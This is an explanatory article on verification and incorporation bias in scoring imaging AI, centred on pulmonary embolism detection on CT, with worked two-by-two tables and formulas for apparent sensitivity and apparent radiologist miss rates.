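# Verification bias in imaging AI: using radiologists' diagnoses or AI flags as the reference standard

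## How imaging AI is scored and why the true diagnosis is often unknown

An imaging AI is software that analyzes a medical scan and classifies it as showing a particular disease or not. Hospitals use it to flag urgent scans, catch findings that a busy radiologist might overlook, and shorten reading times. Before relying on it, they want to know how often its output matches the patients' true diagnoses. But for most scans, nobody learns the true diagnosis, so evaluators substitute the radiologist's report, a second look by experts, later medical records, or sometimes the AI's own output. The choice changes the measured accuracy of both the AI and the radiologist, and verification bias is the best-known of the resulting errors.

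Pulmonary embolism, in which a blood clot lodges in the arteries of the lungs, illustrates the problem. Without timely treatment, 20 to 30% of patients may die (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA*). Blood-thinning drugs work but can cause serious bleeding, so a false alarm can also do harm. The usual test is CT pulmonary angiography, in which staff inject a contrast agent into a vein and scan the chest as it passes through the lung arteries. A clot appears as a dark gap in a bright vessel. The arteries branch from the main trunk into lobar, segmental and subsegmental vessels, and the subsegmental ones can be less than 2 mm wide.

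### The two-by-two table

A hypothetical hospital has 100,000 of these scans, and an all-knowing observer knows which 10,000 patients have a clot. An AI detector runs on every scan, and a positive output is called an AI flag.

| | Clot present | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 9,000 (true positives) | 1,800 (false positives) | 10,800 |
| AI negative | 1,000 (false negatives) | 88,200 (true negatives) | 89,200 |
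| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 88,200 of 90,000, or 98%. Jacob Yerushalmy introduced both terms in 1947, according to Feinstein's *Clinical biostatistics XXXI. On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*.

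Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the columns of the table, but a doctor looking at an AI flag needs the row. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (9,000 of 10,800, or 83%), and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct (88,200 of 89,200, or 98.9%). Both predictive values depend heavily on prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the disease, which is 10% here. Doctors now order the scan far more readily, and the share of scanned patients with an embolism fell from about 25% in the 2000s to around 5% in the most recent trials, according to *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism*. With sensitivity and specificity held at 90% and 98%, the detector's positive predictive value would be 94% at 25% prevalence and 70% at 5%.

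Predictive values therefore mean little when the investigators have set the prevalence. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give the example of a study of spinal abscess that matched 63 patients with 126 controls and reported a positive predictive value of 83%. That figure holds only in a clinic where one patient in three has an abscess. They also don't use "accuracy" in its everyday sense, the percentage of correct answers. In the imaginary hospital, a program that never flagged anything would be correct 90% of the time.

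### Index test, reference standard and definitive test

The index test is the test being evaluated, here usually the AI and sometimes the radiologist. The reference standard is whatever the evaluators use to decide whether a patient has the disease when they score the index test. A definitive test is nearly error-free for that disease. For pulmonary embolism, the traditional definitive test is catheter angiography, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the lung arteries and injects contrast through it.

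In real studies, the reference standard determines which patients are counted as having the disease in the two-by-two table. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) point out in their review, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, that the calculations assume this standard is 100% accurate, so every disagreement counts as an error by the index test. If the AI flags a real clot that the reference standard misses, the flag counts as a false positive and lowers the AI's score.

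A radiologist's reading of a CT scan is a good but not definitive test for embolism. The largest attempt to measure its accuracy was PIOPED II, a multicenter trial that combined several tests into one reference diagnosis. The trial's 2006 paper, *Multidetector computed tomography for acute pulmonary embolism*, reported a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96% for CT angiography, after excluding 51 of 824 scans because their image quality was too poor to give an answer. Scanners have improved since then, but these numbers suggest some caution about using CT readings as the reference standard, as evaluators of embolism detectors tend to do. Zhang and colleagues used the reading of three senior radiologists as their gold standard. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* did the same, and also excluded the scans on which its three radiologists could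 not confidently settle the diagnosis.

The practice extends beyond lung clots to dentistry. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image the AI analyzed, and in one more they could not determine the standard. When a human reading is the reference standard, sensitivity is the probability that the AI agrees with a reader who found disease. It equals the probability of detecting the disease only if the reader's labels match the true diagnoses.

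### Why the truth is missing

Catheter angiography is invasive and carries a risk of complications, so doctors seldom perform it routinely, and even researchers don't always use it. In the original PIOPED study, the predecessor of the trial above, the index test was an older scan that compares air flow and blood flow in the lungs. The scan was normal or near normal in 131 patients. Kohn and colleagues report that only 55 of them had an angiogram, which showed a clot in five. The investigators followed the other 76 clinically, and none developed an embolism, but an angiogram might have revealed clots in some of them that never caused trouble.

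In ordinary care the gap is much wider, because doctors usually stop looking after a negative scan. Kidson, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism and the value of CT pulmonary angiography follow-up*, studied 25,214 CT scans that covered the chest but were ordered for other reasons. Radiologists had reported an unexpected embolism on 260. Doctors ordered a dedicated CT angiogram to check 65 of these reports, and it confirmed 34. A repeat scan adds radiation, contrast agent and cost, and doctors mostly ordered one when the report was doubtful. On a five-point scale where 1 is the most certain, the median grade was 3 among the patients they checked and 1 among the rest. An expert who re-read the unchecked scans upheld 177 of 194 reports. The 52% confirmation rate is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of all 260. Nobody reviewed the nearly 25,000 scans with no reported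 embolism, so the number of missed clots among them is unknown.

Expert review is also expensive for evaluators of AI, so they may verify only some of the scans. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025) tested an embolism detector on scans from 5,042 patients. Two radiologists then established a reference diagnosis for 200 of them: the scans that the AI had called positive and a random selection of those it had called negative. The other 96% had only the AI's result and the original clinical report.

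More reading would not fully solve the problem, since radiologists disagree with one another. Radiologists at one university hospital diagnosed pulmonary embolism on 174 of the 937 CT angiograms performed in a year. In *Overdiagnosis of pulmonary embolism by pulmonary CT angiography* (2015), three chest radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, re-read the positive scans and unanimously rejected 45 of them (25.9%). The share was 59.4% for clots reported in subsegmental arteries. The rate may be lower at other hospitals. In *Computed tomographic pulmonary angiography and pulmonary embolism*, an expert panel overturned only 5 of 66 positive reports (7.6%). Both reviews re-examined only positive scans, so their disagreement rates leave out any clot that the first radiologist overlooked.

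In *Gallium-68 Ventilation/Perfusion PET-CT and CT Pulmonary Angiography for Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis* (2021), Le Pennec, Iravani and colleagues avoided that limitation by having four radiologists independently read every scan from 24 cancer patients. All four agreed that 16 patients had no embolism and that one did, but they disagreed on the other seven. Their kappa was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This estimate is rough because there were only 24 patients and few clots, but the source of the disagreement was fairly clear, since five of the seven cases concerned subsegmental arteries.

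### Verification bias and incorporation bias

Verification bias is error in a test's measured accuracy that arises because a patient's result affects whether or how anyone checks the diagnosis. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described it as "work-up bias" in 1978. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes gave it its present name in a 1983 paper that also offered an early formula for correcting it.

Incorporation bias is error that occurs when the index test's result is used to help decide the reference diagnosis. The term comes from the same 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein.

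The original PIOPED study is at risk of verification bias because patients with normal scans were less likely to get an angiogram. Kohn and colleagues cite a well-known study of a blood test for heart failure as an example of incorporation bias. Two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure with the chest X-rays available to them. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was then the best clinical predictor of the diagnosis. Kohn and colleagues observe that this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight.

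Verification bias has been common in radiology research, and researchers have not always noticed it. *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* (2011) found potential verification bias in 211 (27%) of the 776 articles with sensitivity or specificity as an outcome that four radiology journals published between November 2006 and October 2009. Researchers acknowledged the bias in only 17% of those 211 articles.

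An AI and a human reader can also make errors on the same patients because they are looking at the same image, even without selective checking or any contact between the AI and the reference standard. Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish this from incorporation bias because hiding the AI's output from the human reader prevents incorporation bias but does not help when the image does not show a lesion. In the dental studies, they found no sign that the AI's output had entered the human labels, and the main problem was the shared image.

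### Two invented examples

How much this matters depends on how often the AI and the radiologist are wrong about the same scan. Two versions of the imaginary hospital illustrate this. Each has 100,000 scans, 10,000 of them from patients with a clot. In both, the AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, while the radiologist has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The AI and the radiologist read the scans separately, and the all-knowing observer records whether each patient has a clot.

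| | Both positive | AI only positive | Radiologist only positive | Neither positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent-errors example** | | | | |
| Diseased (10,000) | 8,100 | 900 | 900 | 100 |
| Healthy (90,000) | 18 | 1,782 | 882 | 87,318 |
| **Shared-errors example** | | | | |
| Diseased (10,000) | 8,800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Healthy (90,000) | 700 | 1,100 | 200 | 88,000 |

In the independent-errors example, knowing that the radiologist has missed a clot gives no information about whether the AI will miss it too. The probabilities multiply. Among diseased patients,

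P(both positive) = P(AI positive) × P(radiologist positive) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,

which gives the 8,100 patients in the first cell. The radiologist misses 1,000 clots, and the AI misses 10% of those, its usual rate, leaving 100 that neither reader finds. Among healthy patients the radiologist raises 900 false alarms, and the AI repeats 2% of them, or 18.

In the shared-errors example, the probability that the radiologist and the AI both call a diseased patient positive is 0.88 instead of 0.81. The radiologist again misses 1,000 clots, but the AI now misses 800 of them too. It also repeats 700 of the radiologist's 900 false alarms. Statisticians call this conditional dependence, or correlated errors, meaning that the two results remain linked even among patients with the same true disease status. Each reader's own two-by-two table is identical in the two examples, so sensitivity and specificity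 alone cannot distinguish them.

A discordant scan is one that the radiologist and the AI classify differently. There are 4,464 discordant scans in the independent-errors example and 1,700 in the shared-errors example. A double-negative scan is one that both call negative, and a shared miss is a diseased patient whose scan is double-negative. There are 100 shared misses in the independent-errors example and 800 in the shared-errors example.

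### Why the errors overlap in practice

Kohn and colleagues regard independent errors as less common than correlated ones. Mild or early disease is hard for most tests to detect, and patients who don't have the disease but have a condition that resembles it tend to get false positives on more than one test.

Small clots are the first example. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the AI found every clot in the main trunk and its first two branches, about 90% of those in segmental and subsegmental arteries, and 86% of those further out. The two reading studies above found that radiologists also disagree most in these small vessels. This is partly because the brightness of a vessel barely wider than the smallest unit of the image blends with that of the surrounding tissue. *AI-Based Pulmonary Embolism Detection*, which describes another detector, lists this effect among the difficulties in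 vessels under 2 mm.

Poor contrast hides clots from both radiologists and AI, because a clot is visible only against contrast-filled blood. Of the 38 clots that the AI missed in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 12 involved a complete blockage with no contrast beyond it. Breathing also blurs the vessels, which can hide a real clot or imitate one. Breathing motion was the most common source of difficulty in *Overdiagnosis of pulmonary embolism by pulmonary CT angiography*, and Zhang and colleagues traced 3 of their AI's 16 false positives to breathing or blood-flow artifacts. A consensus statement from European cardiologists and chest imaging specialists, *Optimal approach to performing and reporting computed tomography angiography*, therefore warns that when the arteries are readable only down to the segmental level, a negative CT does not exclude clots in the subsegmental ones.

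Training can increase the overlap. Developers often train an AI on radiologists' labels, and Alkhattab and Bokhary note that a model trained this way may learn to miss the same lesions that the labelers missed. They add that training can also reduce the overlap, since a model may pick up image features that human readers do not use.

Some errors seem specific to the AI. The detector in the study by Zhang and colleagues relied heavily on horizontal slices and missed five thin clots along vessel walls that were easier to see in other planes. It also mistook three veins and a lymph node for clots. A radiologist who scrolls through the scan in several planes has a fair chance of avoiding these mistakes, so the AI's errors probably don't overlap completely with radiologists' errors. The amount of overlap is hard to estimate from this study because it excluded scans with severe motion artifacts,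 where shared errors would be most likely, and because all 38 missed clots were ones that the senior radiologists had seen.

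## Treating the radiologist's report as the truth

Nearly every hospital scan already has a written report, so the report is the easiest reference standard to obtain. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies of deep learning, the technique behind most imaging AI, published between 2015 and 2019. Of these, 355 (66%) used the radiology report as the reference standard, and only 46 (9%) used a pathology report.

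Evaluators usually collect old scans with their reports, use each report to label its scan "disease" or "no disease", run the AI on the scans, and count how often its output matches the label. Zsarnoczay, Rapaka and colleagues did this in *Accuracy of a deep neural network for automated pulmonary embolism detection* with 1,000 CT pulmonary angiograms from one university hospital. After exclusions, they had 903 scans, 110 of them with a reported clot. The AI flagged 93 of the 110 and 39 of the other 793, for a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of 95%.

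Those figures measure clot detection only as accurately as the reports and the labels taken from them identify clots. The procedure also can't evaluate the radiologist, because it would compare the radiologist's report with itself and always find agreement.

### Turning a report into a label

Researchers used to read the reports themselves or write rules that searched for phrases such as "no evidence of". Language models now do much of this work. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 2,923 lung-clot CT reports that radiologists had written in a standard template. The best language models did at least as well as eight radiologists who extracted the same items, and a combination of fixed rules and a language model got 99.8% of the items right. These scores measure agreement with the text of the report, so if the radiologist missed a clot, an extractor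 that records "no embolism" is still counted as correct.

Findings are harder to extract from free-text reports. *Jolia* (2026), which describes an AI model for CT scans, used GPT-5.2 to extract the findings for its benchmark, and a radiologist checked the results for 100 scans. For chest CT, 96.5% of the extracted findings were correct, and GPT-5.2 found 93.8% of the findings in the reports.

High average accuracy can hide errors in the reports that matter most. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label reports of collarbone, elbow and thumb X-rays. It got 98.6% of 61,488 labels right. But each report had at least 25 labels, and between 14% and 29% of the reports contained at least one error, depending on the body part and hospital. The model was much weaker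 at recognizing uncertainty, which it detected in 147 of the 238 reports where a human checker found an uncertain label.

### Hedged wording

Radiologists often express doubt in their reports. About 15% of the findings in the chest X-ray reports analyzed in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) came with a hedge such as "likely", "may" or "cannot be excluded". Readers don't fully agree on how much doubt each phrase expresses. When six doctors judged which of two phrases conveyed more certainty, each doctor's choices matched a ranking built by language models for 66% to 86% of the pairs.

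"Cannot exclude" is especially hard to interpret. A radiologist who writes "cannot exclude a small embolus" may have seen a faint gap in a vessel, or may have seen nothing suspicious on a scan blurred by the patient's breathing. The first is weak evidence of a clot, while the second mostly reports poor image quality. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for how well language models preserve doubt, puts "cannot exclude" in the same category as "possible" and "suspicious for", and puts "degraded by motion" in a different one. An extractor that uses these categories would record a possible clot in both cases.

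Evaluators usually count each uncertain report as a yes or a no, because a two-by-two table has no cell for uncertain cases. In the reports that Fink and colleagues studied, radiologists had diagnosed an embolism in 810 patients, suspected one in 57, and called 26 scans impossible to assess. If a detector flagged 90% of the 810 definite cases and none of the 57 suspected ones, its sensitivity would be 90% with the suspected cases counted as negative and 84% with them counted as positive. Neither rule is likely to be right for all 57. In the study of unexpected embolisms described earlier, doctors used dedicated scans to check some of the reports, most of them doubtful, and confirmed about half of those they checked.

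Evaluators can also exclude unclear cases. Zsarnoczay and colleagues excluded 17 scans with inconclusive reports and 40 with too little contrast in the main lung artery. This avoids arbitrary labels, but it probably makes the AI look more accurate than it is, because scans that a radiologist can't interpret are likely to be hard for software too.

The rule for uncertain labels can matter far more for other findings. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared one radiologist's labels of the reports for 500 chest X-rays with the majority vote of five radiologists who had looked only at the images. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, kappa was 0.46 when every uncertain label was counted as agreeing with the vote and −0.01, no better than chance, when every one was counted as disagreeing. Any real rule would fall between these extremes.

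Kreutzer and colleagues found no significant difference between AI models trained with uncertain labels set to "present" and models trained with them set to "absent". This suggests that the choice matters little for training, although their training data contained few uncertain labels. The result doesn't show how to handle uncertain labels when scoring an AI, because the team had used follow-up images to remove all uncertainty from the test labels.

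### Findings that never reach the report

Evaluators often treat a finding as absent if the report doesn't mention it. Others use a separate code for missing information, but that code may also cover uncertain findings. The labeling instructions in *GreenRFM* (2026) use 1 for present, 0 for explicitly absent, and −1 for a report that "is ambiguous, uncertain, or lacks information", so a suspected finding gets the same code as one the report doesn't mention.

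Radiologists deliberately leave many findings out of their reports. Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, gave 1,000 chest X-rays to one group of radiologists and the matching reports to another. The first group identified an enlarged heart in 121 of the X-rays, and the second identified it in 37 of the reports. Most disagreements concerned findings unrelated to why the doctor had ordered the X-ray, such as old hardware or unchanged signs of aging. *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) describes the same pattern in 500 head MRI scans. Labels taken from the reports had very few false positives but missed many cases of some abnormalities, usually because the report didn't mention them.

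This should be a smaller problem for lung clots, since radiologists have strong reason to report any they see. The bigger worry is clots they miss.

Reports can also contain information that the image lacks. Jain and colleagues found 65 X-rays for which the report listed fluid around the lungs but the five image readers did not. The original radiologist often had earlier X-rays for comparison and could describe the fluid as "decreased", while someone who saw only the new image might miss the small amount that remained. A panel is usually a better reference than one reader, but a panel that sees only the image may do worse on cases like these.

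### Apparent accuracy when errors are independent

Suppose the extraction is perfect, so the label is exactly what the radiologist concluded. Let p be the prevalence, SeA and SpA the AI's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR the radiologist's. The AI's apparent sensitivity is the share of scans with positive reports that the AI also flags.

Positive reports include the clots that the radiologist found and the radiologist's false alarms. As a share of all scans, they are

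p·SeR + (1−p)(1−SpR).

If the errors are independent, the AI flags a fraction SeA of those clots and a fraction 1−SpA of those false alarms. Therefore

apparent sensitivity = [p·SeA·SeR + (1−p)(1−SpA)(1−SpR)] / [p·SeR + (1−p)(1−SpR)].

The same reasoning for negative reports gives

apparent specificity = [p(1−SeA)(1−SeR) + (1−p)·SpA·SpR] / [p(1−SeR) + (1−p)·SpR].

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives equivalent formulas in terms of patient counts.

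In the independent-errors example, 9,000 of the 9,900 positive reports are real clots and 900 are false alarms. The AI flags 8,100 of the clots and 18 of the false alarms, so its apparent sensitivity is 8,118 / 9,900, or 82.0%, instead of the true 90%. Of the 90,100 scans with negative reports, the AI classifies 87,418 as negative, so its apparent specificity is 97.0% instead of the true 98%.

The AI's measured sensitivity is low because the radiologist diagnosed clots in 900 healthy patients, and the evaluators expected the AI to flag them too. The AI found exactly 90% of the real clots that the radiologist found. The 1,000 clots that the radiologist missed lower its measured specificity, not its sensitivity, because the AI flags 900 of them and each one counts as a false positive.

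The rarer the disease, the larger the share of positive reports that are false alarms. With the same two readers, the AI's apparent sensitivity would be 87% at a prevalence of 25% and 75% at a prevalence of 5%. If a hospital starts scanning more low-risk patients, its AI's measured sensitivity could therefore fall even though the software has not changed.

Mistakes in extracting labels from reports have the same effect as mistakes by the radiologist. If a language model wrongly labeled 1% of the negative reports as positive, it would add 901 positive labels, nearly all of them for healthy patients. The imaging AI's apparent sensitivity would drop from 82.0% to 75.4%.

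### Adding correlated errors

Sherwin considers independence reasonable when, for example, the two tests work by different mechanisms. An AI and a radiologist looking at the same scan are a poor fit for that description. The formula can allow for overlap with two covariance terms, which measure how much more often the readers agree than they would by chance:

cD = P(both positive, given disease) − SeA·SeR

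cH = P(both positive, given no disease) − (1−SpA)(1−SpR)

The apparent sensitivity becomes

[p(SeA·SeR + cD) + (1−p)((1−SpA)(1−SpR) + cH)] / [p·SeR + (1−p)(1−SpR)].

The denominator stays the same because it depends only on the radiologist. The numerator of the apparent specificity also grows by p·cD + (1−p)·cH because, if the readers' individual accuracies are fixed, readers who agree more often on positives must also agree more often on negatives.

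In the shared-errors example, cD is 0.88 − 0.81 = 0.07, and cH is about 0.0076. The AI and the radiologist agree on 700 more real clots and 682 more false alarms than in the independent-errors example. The AI flags 9,500 of the 9,900 scans with positive reports.

| AI scored against the report | True value | Independent-errors example | Shared-errors example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 82.0% | 96.0% |
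| Specificity | 98% | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 83.3% | 75.2% | 88.0% |

The same AI looks 8 points worse than it is in one hospital and 6 points better in the other. Subtracting the true sensitivity from the formula gives the condition for an overestimate:

p·cD + (1−p)·cH > (1−p)(1−SpR)(SeA + SpA − 1).

In these examples the right-hand side equals 792 scans per 100,000, and the shared-errors example has 1,382 extra agreements, well above that threshold. With 792 extra agreements, the two errors would cancel and the AI's measured sensitivity would, by chance, equal its true sensitivity of 90%.

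Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, worked out the bias for the general case and rejected the common assumption that correlated errors always make a test look more accurate than it is. In one of their cases, the test and the reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and their errors are moderately correlated. The test's estimated sensitivity is then too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common.

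*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example of how correlated errors can inflate a new test's apparent sensitivity. The reference test detects only half of the patients with typhoid but has no false positives. The new test's apparent sensitivity is 80%, its true value, when the two tests' errors are independent, but rises to 96% when the errors have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with typhoid.

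If evaluators know the radiologist's true accuracy, they can use the independent-errors formula to calculate the AI's true accuracy from its measured accuracy. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested two such corrections on simulated data. The one by Staquet and colleagues worked well when the errors were independent, although it could give impossible values for very rare or very common diseases. Both corrections failed when the errors were clearly correlated.

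The Staquet correction recovers the true sensitivity of 90% in the independent-errors example. In the shared-errors example it gives 105.5%, which is impossible, so evaluators can at least tell that something is wrong. With half as much extra agreement it would give 98%, and they would have no reason to doubt the result.

### Why a better AI loses marks

A perfect detector in the same hospital would flag all 10,000 patients with a clot and nobody else. Scored against the reports, it would have a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 98.9%. The evaluators would count the 1,000 clots that the radiologist missed as false positives, and the radiologist's 900 false alarms as false negatives.

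The AI in the shared-errors example misses 1,000 clots and still gets a higher sensitivity, 96.0%. Software that simply reproduced the radiologist's conclusions would score 100% on both measures. Agreement with reports can therefore reveal a very bad AI, but it can't show that an AI is better than the radiologists who wrote them, and an AI that copies their mistakes may score higher than one that doesn't.

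In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an AI on 23,251 X-ray studies in a Taiwanese emergency department. They treated radiologists' reports as the truth, and the radiologists had written them without seeing the AI's output. The AI had a sensitivity of 74.5%, and only 24.2% of its flags matched a reported fracture. It flagged 1,357 studies with no fracture in the report. The researchers checked 11 cases against chest CTs from the same visit, which confirmed some of the fractures the AI had flagged. They had picked these cases partly for their clinical interest, so the results can't be used to estimate how many of the 1,357 studies showed real fractures. The number could be substantial, though, because rib fractures are easy to miss on a chest X-ray.

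*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* interprets disagreement more harshly, as evidence of poor AI performance. The AI's output differed completely from the radiologists' adjudicated reports in 52.3% of cases and partially in another 31.7%. With so much disagreement, the AI was probably wrong in many cases, but the comparison doesn't show how many. The study lists its reliance on reports among its main limitations.

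### Tooth X-rays checked against tissue

Dentistry is one of the few fields where researchers have measured how much disease their reference standard misses. They did so for apical periodontitis, a tooth-root inflammation. Alkhattab and Bokhary examined 44 AI studies of the condition. Of these, 34 used a reference based on the same images or did not state their reference, and only six used an independent reference suited to detecting current disease. All 11 studies of AI that reads three-dimensional dental CT relied wholly or partly on readings of the same scans.

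Pathologists can examine the tissue around a root under a microscope, mostly in cadavers, and compare it with the X-ray. The X-ray's sensitivity varied widely in these comparisons:

| Image, compared with tissue | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Single film X-ray, human cadavers | 16% |
| Single digital X-ray, human cadavers | 27% |
| Digital X-rays from more than one angle, human cadavers | 38% |
| X-ray, dogs | 77% |
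| Dental CT, human cadavers | 89% |

The human figures come from one series of 67 teeth and may not apply to living patients. Even so, a dentist who labels lesions from a single X-ray probably misses a large share of them.

Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what this would mean for an AI that had learned to imitate the labels. Such an AI flags 90% of the lesions that the human reader saw. It flags the lesions that the reader missed only as often as it flags any tooth labeled healthy, or 2% of the time. If the reader sees 27% of all lesions, the AI's true sensitivity is

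0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.26.

The study would report a sensitivity of 90%. The same calculation gives a smaller overestimate for lung clots, because CT angiography shows most of them. If reader sensitivity were 83%, as in the PIOPED II trial, a reported sensitivity of 90% would correspond to a true sensitivity of about 75%.

This scenario assumes an AI that imitates the radiologist. A real AI may do better or worse, depending on how often it misses the same findings as the radiologist, and a study that has only the radiologist's labels can't show which.

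Two studies of one commercial dental AI product family suggest how large the gap might be. In one, the AI had a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with two people's readings of the same 20 X-rays. The other study covered 339 teeth and compared the AI with two specialists who read dental CT scans without seeing its results. The AI's sensitivity there was 47.9%, while clinicians reading the X-rays had a sensitivity of 65.3%. The studies also differed in their patients and design, so the choice of reference explains only part of the drop, and Alkhattab and Bokhary present the pair as an illustration.

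### A clot detector and 37,272 reports

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility and Diagnostic Impact of AI Triage*, a 2025 evaluation of an embolism detector by Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, had nearly all of these difficulties. The researchers collected 37,272 reports of chest and abdominal CT scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. GPT-4o labeled 538 of the reports as describing a pulmonary embolism. The detector had flagged 354 of those 538 cases, a sensitivity of 65.8%, and its specificity was 99.8%. The researchers concluded that it missed a consequential number of clots.

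The first reason for caution is that some of the labels may be wrong. On 500 reports annotated by radiologists, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 96.1%. At that specificity, it would have wrongly labeled about 1,400 of the negative reports in the full set as positive, but it produced only 538 positive labels in total. Its error rate on the full set must therefore have been much lower, perhaps because the 500 included more difficult reports than usual. But with a disease this rare, even a tiny error rate matters. If GPT-4o mislabeled 0.2% of the negative reports, about 74 of the 538 patients had no reported embolism. If the AI flagged none of those 74, it found 354 of the 464 correctly labeled positives, a sensitivity of 76%.

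The second reason is that radiologists' reports can miss clots. Mansuri and colleagues note that this happens often on scans ordered for other purposes, which is why a hospital might want the software. Their figures imply that the AI flagged roughly 90 scans with no embolism in the report. The study counted all of these as false positives, even if the radiologist had missed a clot. It counted scans as true negatives when both the radiologist and the AI missed a clot, so the true sensitivity could also be lower than 65.8%.

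Some patients had a dedicated lung-artery scan within the next 30 days. It showed clots in 28 of the 40 rescanned patients whom the AI had flagged, and in 78 whom it had not flagged. Some of those clots may have formed after the first scan, and doctors chose whom to scan again, so 28 out of 106 isn't a fair estimate of the AI's sensitivity either.

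## Treating the AI's flags as the truth

Evaluators can also score the radiologist against the AI, with the radiologist as the index test and the AI flag as the reference standard. When the AI flags a scan and the radiologist reports it as negative, the evaluators count a miss by the radiologist. The radiologist's apparent miss rate is the share of flagged scans with negative reports.

In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023) audited radiologists at a British hospital trust. They first ran one program on about 13,000 chest X-rays and CT scans and another on the matching reports, and listed every scan where the first program found something that the second did not find in the report. Senior radiologists reviewed all 330 apparent misses, which covered six conditions, and confirmed 63. For pulmonary embolism, they confirmed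 6 of 52.

Radiologists had reported 65 of the 109 lung nodules on the list of apparent misses, but in words the text program did not recognize. For clots, the main cause of apparent misses was probably false flags from the image program. It checked 2,131 CT scans at a specificity setting of 98%, so it would have raised about 43 false flags even if the radiologists had missed nothing, close to the 46 flags that the reviewers rejected.

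### The case for using flags

The approach still has advantages. Software can go through a hospital's whole archive, including thousands of scans with normal reports that no hospital would pay an expert to read again. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and it applies the same threshold to every radiologist's scans. Few of these patients ever have an angiogram, the definitive test, so an audit that waited for one would never happen. And even if many flags are wrong, they might be wrong equally often for everyone, in which case a difference between two radiologists or two years would still be informative.

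Some detectors are also accurate enough that their unreviewed flags come close to an expert-reviewed diagnosis. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested one on scans from 3,316 patients, and experts reviewed the scans where the AI and the original report disagreed. They found that the AI had missed 23 of 717 embolisms and raised two false flags, while the original reports had missed 60. Treating every AI flag as a real embolism would have given the radiologists a miss rate of 62 out of 696, or 8.9%, compared with 8.4% after the review. The two rates are close because the AI raised so few false flags, which is unusual, and because more than a fifth of the patients had an embolism. Neither rate includes embolisms that both the AI and the radiologist missed, since the experts didn't review those scans.

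In practice, a detector may not analyze every eligible scan. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) covers four months of a commercial detector's use at a Dublin hospital. The detector did not analyze 1,179 of 5,523 eligible scans (21.3%). About half of these were heart and neck-artery scans, most of which never reached the software because of a routing problem.

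A fixed threshold also does not guarantee equal performance on every kind of scan. Judged against the radiologists' reports, the Dublin detector found 7 of 9 clots on scans taken late in the arterial phase, when contrast fills the arteries, and 9 of 16 on scans taken in the later venous phase. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but the detector may perform differently for a radiologist who reads mostly one type of scan than for a colleague who reads mostly the other.

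### The apparent miss rate

The flags consist of the clots that the AI found and its false alarms. As a share of all scans, they are

p·SeA + (1−p)(1−SpA).

If the errors are independent, the radiologist reports a clot on a fraction SeR of the first group and a fraction 1−SpR of the second. All other flags count as misses, so

apparent miss rate = 1 − [p·SeA·SeR + (1−p)(1−SpA)(1−SpR)] / [p·SeA + (1−p)(1−SpA)].

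The formula is easier to interpret in terms of the AI's positive predictive value (PPV):

apparent miss rate = PPV·(1−SeR) + (1−PPV)·SpR.

The radiologist's true miss rate, 1−SeR, applies only to the correct flags. For the false flags, the formula uses the radiologist's specificity, so a radiologist who is better at recognizing healthy patients gets a higher apparent miss rate. In the independent-errors example, the AI's positive predictive value is 83.3%, and the apparent miss rate is 0.833 × 10% + 0.167 × 99% = 24.8%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

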